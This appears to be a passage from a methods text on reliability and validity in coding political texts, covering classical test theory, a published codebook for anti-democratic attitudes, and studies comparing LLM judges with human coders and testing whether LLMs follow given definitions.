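Researchers can find disagreement between coders by comparing their labels, but they have no equally direct way to check whether the labels fit the concept. Students who follow *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding texts, revise their scheme until they reach adequate agreement with a second coder. They could finish without noticing that a revision had excluded part of the concept.

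### The case for a trade-off

Keyword rules, such as labelling every post that contains "rigged election", are the extreme case of increasing agreement by sacrificing validity. Nakamura and colleagues point out that holistic judgement may track the concept better, but it leaves more for each reader to decide, so readers agree less.

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) go further in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, arguing that not all disagreement is error. Suppose a senator posts that judges "should remember who appointed them". Half the coders see a threat to the courts, and half see a complaint about ingratitude. If a new group of coders splits the same way, the split reflects something true about the post, and Baden and colleagues call it *valid disagreement*. A rule that made everyone choose "threat" would raise agreement by hiding the second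 reading. They describe this as "buying reliability at the cost of validity".

Psychologists had found a related problem in mental tests. Past some point, making a test more reliable can make it less valid, which Loevinger named the *attenuation paradox* in 1954. Reliability here means consistency between a test's items, not between raters. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) praises Tucker's 1946 analysis of the problem. For example, if researchers refined a checklist of ten equally common signs of hostility until the signs correlated perfectly, a post that showed one sign would show all ten. Every post would then score 0 or 10, and the checklist couldn't separate mild hostility from severe.

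Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the paradox was real but smaller than it looked. It persisted when he used a coefficient suited to curved relationships, though over a narrower range, and he thought its frequency in actual testing was greatly exaggerated. He also argued that the basic question is how well a test discriminates for a specified decision. If a feed only sorts posts into "demote" and "leave alone", losing the finer gradations may matter little.

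So the attenuation paradox alone is a fairly weak reason to distrust high agreement. A more ordinary danger is that the parts of a concept coders argue about are the easiest for codebook writers to leave out.

### Why reliability still sets a limit

Hayes and Krippendorff write that researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after demonstrating the data's reliability. ConPsy, a checklist for researchers who analyse questionnaires, makes the stronger claim that "a tool cannot be valid unless shown reliable". *To Check or Not to Check?*, a commentary on ConPsy, strongly disagrees, because raising reliability can lower validity, especially when an instrument covers several facets that differ in reliability. Elsewhere, Krippendorff makes the milder claim that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions.

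Classical test theory, the standard mathematical account of measurement error in psychology, shows how far each side is right. Suppose a coder's score for a post is

$$X = T + E$$

where $T$ is the average score that endless coders would give the post under the same codebook, and $E$ is this coder's own random error. Reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from $T$, and it equals the correlation between two such coders. Let $C$ be the post's true position on the concept. If $E$ is unrelated to both $T$ and $C$, then

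$$\text{corr}(X, C) = \text{corr}(T, C) \times \sqrt{r} \leq \sqrt{r}$$

The left-hand side is the validity of one coder's scores. It can't exceed the square root of reliability, because $\text{corr}(T, C)$ can't exceed 1. A codebook with reliability 0 therefore has validity 0, as Krippendorff's side would expect. But one with reliability 0.60, which Krippendorff's cut-offs would rule out, could have a validity as high as 0.77. High reliability only raises this limit, and how close a codebook comes to it depends on $\text{corr}(T, C)$, which measures how well the written rule fits the concept.

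In an invented example, a researcher wants to measure contempt for the other party's supporters. Her broad codebook asks whether a post treats them as unworthy of respect, while her narrow one asks whether the post calls them an insulting name. We assume that we know how contemptuous each post really is, and that one coder's scores have the reliability and validity in the first and third rows below.

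| Invented figures | Broad codebook | Narrow codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, one coder | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible validity, one coder | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Actual validity, one coder | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reliability, average of four coders | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Validity, average of four coders | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Validity, unlimited coders | 0.97 | 0.51 |

The figures for four coders come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which for the broad codebook gives a reliability of 4 × 0.60 / (1 + 3 × 0.60) ≈ 0.86. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so it becomes 0.75 × √(0.857/0.60) ≈ 0.90. The same calculation barely changes the narrow codebook's figures, because its coders made few random errors. Coders who follow its rule correctly all miss posts such as "I'd never let one of them near my kids", so adding more coders would not catch them.

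Even with a single coder, the broad codebook produces more valid scores than the narrow one, and it would do so unless its reliability fell below about 0.27. Yet a researcher who followed Krippendorff's cut-offs would discard the broad codebook and publish with the narrow one, because she could estimate the 0.60 and the 0.95 from her data but not the 0.75 and the 0.50.

The example's result depends on the numbers chosen. A narrow codebook can fit a concept well, and a broad one can give coders so little guidance that they agree on the wrong thing. The formula also assumes that coders' errors are independent.

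### The codebook for anti-democratic attitudes

The codebook that Jia, Hancock and colleagues wrote for their political feed is a good real example because they published it in full. They started from eight variables that Voelkel and colleagues had measured in a study of 32,059 people. Two team members turned each variable into a scale for rating posts, from 1 (no sign of the attitude) to 3 (strong presence). The same two people then rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023.

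| Variable | Definition | Features that raters look for | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike for opposing partisans | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 0.889 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to forgo democratic principles for partisan gain | Such support; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 0.798 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against opposing partisans | Such support; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 0.697 |
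| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore undemocratic practices to elect one's own candidates | Such support; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 0.798 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to collaboration across parties | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | 0.810 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | 0.775 |
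| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with opposing partisans | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; damaging events such as a mass shooting | 0.807 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism of facts that favour the other party's worldview | Partial facts or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration | 0.756 |
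| Total score (8 to 24) | | | 0.895 |

Three of the eight variables reach Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.800, and the total score is more reliable than any of them. Sums are often more reliable than their parts because independent errors partly cancel. But all eight coding rules include emotion or exaggeration, and six include name-calling. If two coders agree that a post is emotional, that one judgement can shift several of their scores in the same direction. Much of the total's reliability may therefore come from agreement about tone.

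For partisan animosity, a post scores 1 if it contains neither name-calling nor emotion, 2 if it contains one, and 3 if it contains both. Name-calling is a reasonable sign of dislike for opposing partisans, though the rule misses contempt expressed politely. Emotion is a poorer sign because people get emotional about many things besides the other party. It also didn't come from the survey; the researchers added it while developing the coding scheme.

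The rule for undemocratic practices departs further from its definition. A post scores 1 if it has none of the three features, 2 if it contains name-calling or emotion but no support for such practices, and 3 if it has all three. Name-calling alone is therefore enough for a 2. The prompt gives closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other party as an example of an undemocratic practice, but a calm post supporting such closures fits none of the listed scores. The rule for partisan violence has the same gap. The gap may be a drafting mistake, since the rule for undemocratic candidates gives calm support a 2.

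Two invented posts show how the printed rules could affect a ranking. In one, a mayor writes, "Heartbroken tonight. Captain Ruiz gave thirty years to our fire department." The post is emotional, so it scores 2 on six variables. The other two rules give no score for emotion alone, but even if a rater gives it a 1 on both, its total is 14. In the other post, a party official writes, "We should close some polling stations in areas that vote for the other side. It would help us win." This post takes a stance on a controversial issue, so it scores 2 for biased evaluation of facts. If a rater fills the gap in the rule for undemocratic practices with a 3 and gives a 1 on each of the other six variables, its total is 11. A feed that demoted high scores would put the mayor's tribute below the proposal to close polling stations.

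The two coders probably didn't apply the printed rule literally. They gave 99% of the 200 posts set aside for testing a 1 for undemocratic practices. Under the rule, only posts with no name-calling, emotion or exaggeration should get a 1, and it's hard to believe that 99% of popular political posts were so restrained. On the six variables other than undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates, about 27% of the coders' ratings were above 1. The coders seem to have understood that the undemocratic-practices score was for posts about undemocratic practices, despite the rule's wording.

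That was sensible, but it changes what their agreement means. The coders had written the scheme themselves, so a high alpha could reflect a shared understanding that isn't in the text. A new team with only the printed rules might agree less, or agree on different scores. GPT-4 received the printed rules, and this may be one reason it agreed so poorly with the coders on undemocratic practices. The alpha of 0.798 for this variable is also not very informative, since it probably depends on a handful of posts that scored above 1.

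### From a person's attitude to a property of a text

Voelkel and colleagues measured attitudes by asking people questions, such as whether their party should reject the results of elections it loses. Posts can't answer survey questions, so Jia, Hancock and colleagues rated a post by how much it would promote each attitude in its audience.

This makes the rating a prediction about readers' reactions, which can differ from what the post expresses. A Republican's insult to Democrats expresses animosity towards Democrats, but a Democrat who reads it may come away angrier at Republicans. A sober news report that one party is purging voter rolls may produce a good deal of animosity while expressing none. The raters' features mostly concern what a post expresses and how heatedly, so the codebook shifts from an attitude, to an effect on readers, to features of the wording. Coders can apply the wording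 features far more easily, since nobody can tell from a post how it will affect its readers.

Baden and colleagues think content analysts should avoid relying on how audiences read a text, because readers' motives and beliefs vary too much for coders to agree. On that view, the researchers were right to rate the wording, but they would need separate evidence that the wording affects readers. Their experiments provide some, since demoting high-scoring posts reduced partisan animosity compared with an engagement-based feed. Demotion had no detectable effect on support for undemocratic practices, which the researchers suggest is harder to shift in a short experiment. Another possible reason is that the coders considered hardly any posts in the feed undemocratic, so there was little to demote.

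The researchers don't claim that their way of measuring the construct is perfect. They expect others to refine the codebook, and they write that their work "is not dependent on the exact operationalization". This seems a fair defence of the method, since someone could correct the rule for undemocratic practices and still follow the same steps from a construct to a ranked feed.

It is a weaker defence of the name. If the scores mostly track heated partisan language, the experiments show that demoting such language reduces animosity. That would be worth knowing, but a user who hears that a feed demotes "anti-democratic attitudes" will expect it to catch the party official's calm proposal. The researchers also recognize a political drawback in the choice of features, noting that anger may be appropriate in the face of injustice and that protest is a critical part of political discourse. Their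 remedy is to balance several values in the ranking, but a rule that counts support for undemocratic practices separately from emotion would address part of the problem in the scoring itself.

### Ways to keep the concept broad, and what they cost

Researchers can use several narrow indicators that each cover a different part of the concept. For contempt, these might be insulting names for the other side, claims that its members are less than human, refusals to have contact with them, and pleasure in their misfortunes. Coders could apply each indicator fairly reliably, and together the indicators could cover much more of the concept than any single one.

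How much this helps depends on how strongly the indicators overlap. If $k$ indicators each correlate at $v$ with the concept and at $\rho$ with one another, and vary by the same amount, their total has a validity of

$$\frac{kv}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}}$$

Suppose four indicators each have a validity of 0.50. If they correlate at only 0.2 with each other, their total has a validity of 0.79. If they correlate at 0.8, the total's validity is just 0.54, because the indicators are largely redundant. Yet internal consistency, which measures how strongly the items on a checklist go together, is only 0.50 for the better set and 0.94 for the worse one. A codebook writer who chose items by internal consistency would therefore pick the worse set. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on how psychologists construct questionnaires, criticizes the field's heavy reliance on internal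 consistency when choosing items.

Eight rules that all count emotion may have the same weakness as the overlapping indicators. It would help to have raters record name-calling once, emotion once, and support for undemocratic practices separately. This would require more labelling and a decision about how to weight the features. Coder agreement can't determine, for example, how many insults should equal one call to ignore an election result.

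Another option is to keep the broad rule and use more raters. In the invented example, using four coders raised validity from 0.75 to 0.90 but cost four times as much. For the Facebook posts, each coder had to give 405 × 8 = 3,240 ratings, so four would have given nearly 13,000. A study could manage that, but no platform could have four people read every post. Repeated runs of one LLM would be cheap, but they can't replace four coders whose errors are independent. Baden and colleagues point out that crowd coders' individual biases may each add little error, whereas misclassification by computational tools always follows a pattern.

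Averaging also assumes that each post has one right score and that coders who differ from it are mistaken. When two readings are both valid, the average describes neither. An "unclear" label avoids this because coders no longer have to guess at a remark like the senator's. But Baden and colleagues observe that residual categories such as "other" are still treated as the one correct answer. If one coder marks the remark as unclear and another as a threat, alpha counts this as an ordinary disagreement.

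The label "unclear" also suits only some of the texts that coders disagree on. Baden and colleagues distinguish texts that contain too little information, texts that support several meanings at once, and texts whose meaning is plain but fits more than one category. "Unclear" describes a text with too little information. For a text with several meanings, coders need to be able to record more than one, and *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* presents a tool for assessing reliability when they do. If the categories overlap, the codebook needs fixing, and marking the text as unclear would wrongly attribute the problem to the text.

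Researchers can include the uncertainty in their results. If coders find that 10% of posts threaten the courts and another 5% are unclear, the estimate should be a range from 10% to 15%. Nakamura and colleagues have used a similar principle to develop bounds for later analyses, treating disagreement between LLMs as a sign that a text is ambiguous. A feed can't use a range, though, because it has to give the senator's post a single position. Politicians often write ambiguously on purpose, so that different audiences hear different things or so they can deny the worse reading. A feed that leaves every unclear post alone rewards politicians for this ambiguity.

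None of these remedies shows whether the codebook has become too narrow, so researchers also need a check that doesn't use it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports that an American Psychological Association committee distinguished four types of validity, each requiring a different kind of research. One suitable check for the codebook on anti-democratic attitudes would be to have political scientists who had never seen the rules rank a set of posts by how anti-democratic they were, then compare the ranking with the scores. The set would have to include calm proposals and emotional tributes, since a random sample of popular posts might contain too few to expose the problem. This check takes fairly little work, but it relies on the experts' own idea of the concept, and they may disagree with each other.

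The other check would test the claim that a post promotes an attitude. Researchers could show randomly chosen readers one post each, then measure their attitudes and see whether high-scoring posts had larger effects. No expert would need to define anything. But a single post presumably changes people very little, so the study would need a huge sample. It would also have to be repeated as the topics and slogans in the feed changed.

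## Side-by-side comparisons of LLM judges and human coders

The claim that LLMs label texts better than people dates from 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT labelled stance, relevance, topic and frame more accurately in four datasets, at about a thirtieth of the cost per item. But the "correct" answers were other people's labels, so the study couldn't show whether those people were right. Törnberg made a bolder claim for GPT-4, which he found more accurate than both experts and crowd workers at identifying the party of whoever wrote a political tweet. Party affiliation is a fact, so he could check the answers without relying on a coder's judgement. Incivility can't be checked against a record in this way, and a model that can guess someone's party from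 a few words may still be unable to apply a codebook.

### The same codebook for people and models

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's data. Three people and 13 LLMs released between May 2024 and April 2026 labeled the texts with the same codebook. The researchers didn't treat anyone's labels as correct. If LLMs apply a codebook as reliably as people do, a model and a person should agree about as often as two people do.

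The three human coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students in political science. They worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases, because the models would not have had access to what they decided together. Their agreement ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. The table shows eight of the 14 tasks, and its third column is calculated from the published rates of agreement between pairs of coders.

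| Concept | Texts | Texts out of 100 on which all three people agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from a laboratory election game | 98 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | Survey answers about the personal costs of climate action | 90 | 0.75 |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 82 | 0.73 |
| Moral rhetoric | Statements in party manifestos | 77 | 0.46 |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters about guns | 58 | 0.41 |
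| Commercial issues | Interviews with retired diplomats | 85 | 0.37 |
| Smoking-ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 55 | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | 30 | −0.02 |

All three coders agreed on only 30 texts in 100 for emotive rhetoric, which is very poor, since three people tossing coins would all agree on about 25. In one disputed speech, a minister thanks an MP for running an effective campaign, and coders had to decide whether a routine courtesy like this counts as emotive. The coders agreed on many more texts for commercial issues than for gun control, but alpha is lower for commercial issues because few of the interview texts were about commerce.

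On the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4, agreement among the three people averaged 0.61. The 12 models other than Mistral-7B, the oldest, agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the people averaged 0.28, and these models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. Disagreement among the 13 models was equivalent to a split of about 96–4 when all three people agreed, and about 85–15 when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the rules, so researchers shouldn't assume that a model is wrong whenever it differs from a person. The improvement from rewriting the Cold War codebook fits this explanation. Of the six general features of a text they tested, including length, rare words and hedging, only length predicted disagreement,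 and only for people. Texts may therefore be hard to code under a particular rule, as the minister's thanks were, rather than hard in general.

The study also included 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. Half of these were the texts on which the models disagreed most, which lowered all the agreement scores. Across the 14 tasks, average agreement with the three researchers was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The models agreed with the researchers more than the crowd did on 11 tasks. The crowd did clearly better on one, which asked whether descriptions of state-media videos portrayed Western countries as dysfunctional (0.43 against 0.22). On gun control, both crowd and models scored about −0.15, slightly worse than chance. Workers' education, political knowledge and news habits did not predict their agreement with the researchers once the analysis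 accounted for differences between tasks.

### Are people and models equivalent?

Nakamura and colleagues describe people and LLMs as "observationally equivalent" coders, but a model can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still interpret the codebook differently.

A model can agree with human coders as well as they agree with each other and still interpret the codebook differently. The validity formula from classical test theory shows how, if we treat alpha as roughly a correlation. Suppose that two people's labels correlate at 0.61, and that they fall short of 1 only because each person makes random errors. A model that shared their interpretation of the codebook and made no random errors would correlate with each of them at √0.61 ≈ 0.78. A model that correlates with them at only 0.61 might share their interpretation and make as many random errors as they do.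 Or it might make no random errors but apply a different interpretation, one that correlates at 0.61/0.78 ≈ 0.78 with theirs. Only the random errors would average out over thousands of posts.

The published figures suggest that the models share something that the people lack. On the seven less reliable tasks, two of the people disagreed on about 25% of texts on average, while two models picked at random disagreed on about 15%. On the more reliable tasks, the figures were about 13% and 12%. The models may have followed the written rules more closely, or they may share habits from similar training data, but comparing labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

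The human coders were also a fairly weak benchmark. They had no training on the tasks and no practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They were also testing their own hypotheses, which gave them a stake in the results.

The codebooks are another weakness. Most of the original studies had not published one, so GPT-5.5 drafted them from the articles, with definitions and rules of no more than ten words, and the researchers corrected the drafts. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 models compared, and rules drafted by an LLM may suit LLMs. Eight of the 14 concepts were also never meant for coders. They came from topic models, programs that find groups of words that tend to occur together. Researchers then name each group, for example "art of rulership". People understandably struggle to apply a ten-word definition of such a group. The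 highest alpha was for negative campaigning, the only concept whose original study had used a panel of human coders to label its texts.

Nakamura and colleagues checked these weaknesses in several ways. In three of the studies, the original annotators had labelled the same yes-or-no concept, and the researchers disagreed with those labels no more than with each other. They also recruited five specialists with doctorates, who each labelled 20 texts on climate security or fiscal policy. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models, which is not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The researchers' own agreement also fell from 93% to 60%. This is probably the best evidence that the texts or rules were ambiguous, since subject knowledge didn't resolve the difficult cases, though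 it comes from only 40 texts.

To check the codebooks, they repeated the comparison with three by other researchers, using 100 texts for each. One came from Benoit, Conway and colleagues' crowd-labelling study of British manifestos. Its six expert coders agreed with each other at 0.45 on the policy area of a sentence, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them at about 0.44. For another codebook, on nostalgia in party manifestos, the original coders agreed with each other at 0.56 and with GPT-5.5 at 0.54.

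Results were less even on the third codebook, the long one on political violence in Pakistan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three researchers. An untrained person may lose track of 12 categories with exceptions that have their own exceptions, whereas a model receives the full codebook with its prompt. Some of the original labels may also have been in the models' training data.

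The checks make it unlikely that poor codebooks or unusual coders explain the main result. They support the claim that, with written rules and no training, recent LLMs agree with careful readers about as often as those readers agree with each other. This is a narrower claim than equivalence, and the checks don't show how LLMs would compare with people who had trained together on a codebook.

### Trained coders, with an expert who doesn't know the source

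In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five LLMs independently code 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI assistant. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive any number of them, including none. The human coders had backgrounds in education and went through three rounds of calibration before coding the messages.

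When raters can choose several codes, researchers need a measure of overlap. Liu and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that two raters both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a person chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and a model chooses "Grading" and "Generate Feedback to Students", they share one of the three codes they chose between them, an overlap of 0.33. Codes that neither chose don't count, which matters because about 70 of the 72 codes are absent from a typical message.

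The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Liu and colleagues tested whether this gap meant that the models coded worse, as most researchers would assume, by showing pairs of code sets to an education researcher who had taken no part in the coding. For each message, she saw two sets without knowing where they came from, and chose the better one or said that both or neither were adequate. She had a clear preference in 515 of the 555 pairs with one human and one LLM set, choosing the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the LLM set 250 times (48.5%).

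This even split depends heavily on the choice of models. She preferred the model 59% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, 58% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 49% for GPT-5.5, 40% for GPT-4o and 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The combined rate was 55% for the first three models and 39% for the last two. Someone who tested only one of these models could have concluded that LLMs were better than trained coders or clearly worse, depending on the model.

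Calibration may be one reason the human coders agreed so much more with each other, even though an expert didn't prefer their work. The coders recorded their decisions about borderline cases in a protocol, which Liu and colleagues don't list among the materials they gave the models. The models did receive the codebook and the definitions that the coders had written. Some of the coders' extra agreement may therefore come from rules that only they knew.

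The human coders may also have shared a habit of leaving codes out. For a code about skills in English language arts, the overlap between people was 0.48, close to their average, but in disputed cases the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses of the code and 30% of the human uses. The opposite was true of other codes, such as "Tiered Scaffolding", which requires the coder to infer that a teacher wants support at different levels. In disputed cases for that code, she endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. These percentages are rough because the typical code had only about 18 disputed pairs.

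The weak point of the design is that it relies on one expert. If trained coders overlap at only 0.52, a second expert could easily have made different choices, and nobody knows how often the two would have agreed. A general preference for fuller lists could also explain part of her ranking. The three models she liked best applied between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages with no code. There is also a possible conflict of interest, since two of the seven authors work for a company called Colleague AI, and Liu and colleagues withhold the name of the platform the messages came from. The study shows convincingly that agreement and an expert's preference can rank coders differently, but it is much weaker evidence about who coded better.

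### Labels from a jury of models

Both of these studies contain many texts on which careful readers disagree. Haman tried to keep such texts out of his benchmark, ContentBench, which has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. Each is sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. He then checked all 1,000 labels himself.

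He tested 59 models, nearly all of which could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The ten best agreed with the jury on 97% to 99.8% of posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, managed about 80% on the half of the benchmark in which the five categories are equally common. Most errors in that half involved sarcasm. The average model recognized 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% of the posts in each other category. Only 12 of the 59 models recognized the sarcasm in a post gushing over a finding that holds up "provided participant 12 remains in the sample".

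These results are a good reason to distrust older studies that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to show that LLMs can't read tone. They also show that readers can disagree about a text with a reasonably clear answer because some of them miss the joke. A text that divides both people and models therefore isn't necessarily ambiguous, which is a reason for caution about Nakamura and colleagues' argument.

But ContentBench can't show that LLMs match human coders, because no team of human coders labelled the posts. A high score means that a cheap model agrees with three expensive ones, two of which wrote the texts. Haman also discarded every candidate post on which the three disagreed, and in Nakamura and colleagues' study, people tended to disagree about texts of that kind too. A model could therefore score 99% on ContentBench and still reach an alpha of only 0.4 with human coders on ordinary political speeches.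 Haman acknowledges similar limits to his labels and plans to add human-coded tasks.

### Human labels and outside facts on a large scale

*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) reports the largest comparison in this group. OpenAI supported the research, and two of the three authors worked there. The comparison used over 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, each with up to 200 texts, built from more than 300 datasets with human labels. In the median task, the best models gave the same label as the human consensus on 85% of texts. Agreement ranged from about 70% to 95% across the middle half of tasks and was around 50% at the tenth percentile.

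The test covers enough tasks that it's hard to argue LLMs only do well on a few convenient examples. But for someone choosing a judge for one construct, the range of accuracy matters as much as the median, because they can't know in advance whether a construct like "partisan animosity" will turn out like the median task or like the ones near 50%. Accuracy, like percent agreement, can also be high even when a model does badly on a rare label.

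Asirvatham and colleagues also asked whether a model matches the consensus better than an individual person does. They correlated each human rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores, and the model's scores with the average of all the human raters' scores. GPT-5 did better than the typical person on 13 of 23 variables, worse on 3 and about the same on 7. The method gives the model a small advantage, because an average of more raters contains less random error.

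The larger problem is that 21 of the 23 variables came from V-Dem's expert ratings of countries. For these, the model had no text to read. It received a country, a year and a definition, and had to rate, for example, press freedom in the United States in 1823 from what it had learned in training. This tests historical knowledge and is weak evidence of whether a model can apply a codebook to a post. On the two variables that did require reading, GPT-5 was better than people at rating the politeness of online requests and comments, and slightly worse at rating the formality of sentences.

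Some of their tests checked models against outside facts instead of human raters. GPT-5 read film reviews and estimated the scores the reviewers had given. It did about as well on reviews written after its training data ended as on earlier ones. In another test, a model rated American counties on residents' willingness to borrow money, based on reports about local online content. The ratings tracked county credit scores that became public only later, so the model can't have memorized them. But a credit score doesn't measure willingness to borrow, since someone may borrow eagerly and always repay on time. The film scores are a better test, because a reviewer's score is a direct measure of the opinion the model has to infer.

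### What each kind of reference can settle

Suppose a feed demotes posts that show partisan animosity, and someone posts "Typical of them. What did you expect?" under a story about a senator's tax fraud. Three trained coders label the post as not showing animosity because it doesn't name a party, but the LLM judge labels it as animosity because "them" probably means the senator's party. Whether the judge made a mistake depends on what we compare its label with.

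If the reference is the consensus of trained coders, a judge that disagrees with it is wrong. This is the right reference when a designer wants the model to stand in for those coders, for example to reproduce the effects of an earlier experiment that used their labels. The model's agreement with the coders should then be compared with their agreement with each other, since 0.60 is a good result if the coders agree at 0.61 and a poor one if they agree at 0.90. But if the coders all overlook hostility that doesn't name its target, a judge that correctly detects it will get a lower score.

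Known correct answers could show that the coders were mistaken, but they rarely exist for constructs like animosity. A researcher could find out whom "them" referred to by asking the person who wrote the post. That wouldn't settle whether contempt for a party over one senator's crime counts as animosity, which depends on the definition. Designers can create some known answers by writing test posts that fit or break a rule. A judge that mislabels those posts has a clear defect, but one that passes may still do badly on posts that weren't written for the test.

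A blind comparison suits posts like this, where the coders and the judge gave different labels and neither is presumed right. An expert who doesn't know who or what assigned each label can't favour people over models, or the reverse. But her choice shows only which label she prefers, and she may prefer the judge's because it fits her own idea of animosity, even if the codebook requires a named party. A designer could reduce this problem by giving the codebook to several experts, asking each to cite the rule behind her choice, and measuring how often they agree. If they also disagree about the senator post, the designer should decide whether unnamed targets count and write that into the codebook before blaming either the coders or the model.

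## Tests of whether an LLM judge follows the definition it is given

An LLM judge can agree with trained coders without using their codebook. Suppose a codebook counts a post as uncivil only if it insults a person, and the coders find 20 such posts in a sample of 100. The judge instead flags exactly the posts that contain a swear word. If 17 of the 20 insulting posts contain swearing, and so do 3 of the other 80, the judge and the coders agree on 94 posts and kappa is 0.81. The same judge would miss most of the incivility on a forum where people rarely swear when they insult each other, even though many researchers would accept that kappa as proof that the judge works.

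To expose this shortcut, researchers have to alter the codebook or the text so that the rule and the shortcut lead to different labels. Collecting more labels from the same kind of text won't expose it.

### Altering the codebook

Halterman and Keith devised seven tests and ran them with the codebook on political violence in Pakistan. They used small, publicly downloadable models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They ran the first four tests, which need no human labels, on four models, and the other three tests on two of those models.

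| Test | What the model should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Answer only with labels that are in the codebook | Three of four models did well |
| 2. Definition recovery | Name the category when the "text" is its definition, copied word for word | The same three did well |
| 3. Codebook examples | Correctly label the examples printed in the codebook | The same three did well |
| 4. Category order | Give the same labels when the categories appear in reverse or random order | All four changed some labels |
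| 5. Exclusion rule | Apply an added exclusion only to texts that meet it | Both models did poorly |
| 6. Generic labels | Label texts correctly when the categories have names like "LABEL_1" | Both did worse than with the real names |
| 7. Swapped labels | Follow the definitions when each one has another category's name | Both did worse than with the real names |

The first three tests only require the model to find matching text in its prompt. A model that fails them can't be relied on to use the codebook, but passing them is little evidence that it can. A model that passes with one codebook may also fail with another. Mistral-7B returned valid labels for the 12 Pakistani categories, but in a sample of manifesto statements with 142 categories, 45% of its outputs broke the instructions. Some gave several labels, and some gave labels that don't exist.

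For the exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. They tested all four combinations of original or altered codebook with original or altered document. The model should drop the label only when both the note and the sentence are present. It must get all four combinations right to pass, because a model that does not apply the note would still get three right.

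The elephant rule was artificial, but Mistral-7B made the same kind of mistake with a real exclusion. The manifesto codebook excludes education from the category for supporting welfare. Given a statement in favour of more education funding, the model chose the welfare label and offered the education label as an alternative.

The last two tests measure how far a model relies on a category's name. One swaps the names of categories, and the other replaces them with generic names. If the definition of a riot appears under the name "ASSASSINATION", a report of a clash between two student federations should get the label "ASSASSINATION". A model that answers "RIOT" is relying on the usual meaning of the name instead of the definition. Swapping is a harsh test because a model could treat the mismatch as a mistake in the prompt and correct it. Generic names seem fairer because they don't contradict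 the definitions. Even with generic names, a drop in accuracy could mean that the definition is incomplete and the model had been using the original name to fill the gaps.

Other results also suggest that the model relied heavily on the category names. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook, Mistral-7B matched the human labels better with the category names alone than with names and definitions. It also labelled one news story "RALLY" when its first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

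Training on labelled examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on the Pakistani texts from 0.53 to 0.82. F1 combines how many of a category's cases a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. But a model that has seen 20,978 labelled examples may have learned the coders' habits instead of the written rules. Giving the trained model the swapped-label test would help to show which it learned.

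These scores are a poor guide to the models that designers would use in 2026, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to score higher. The tests still apply, though, and anyone can run the first four on a current model before paying people to label texts.

### Altering the text

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, kept the criterion fixed and edited the texts. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit alters the construct. Studies of judges have concentrated on the first condition, but a judge that gave every text the same verdict would meet it perfectly.

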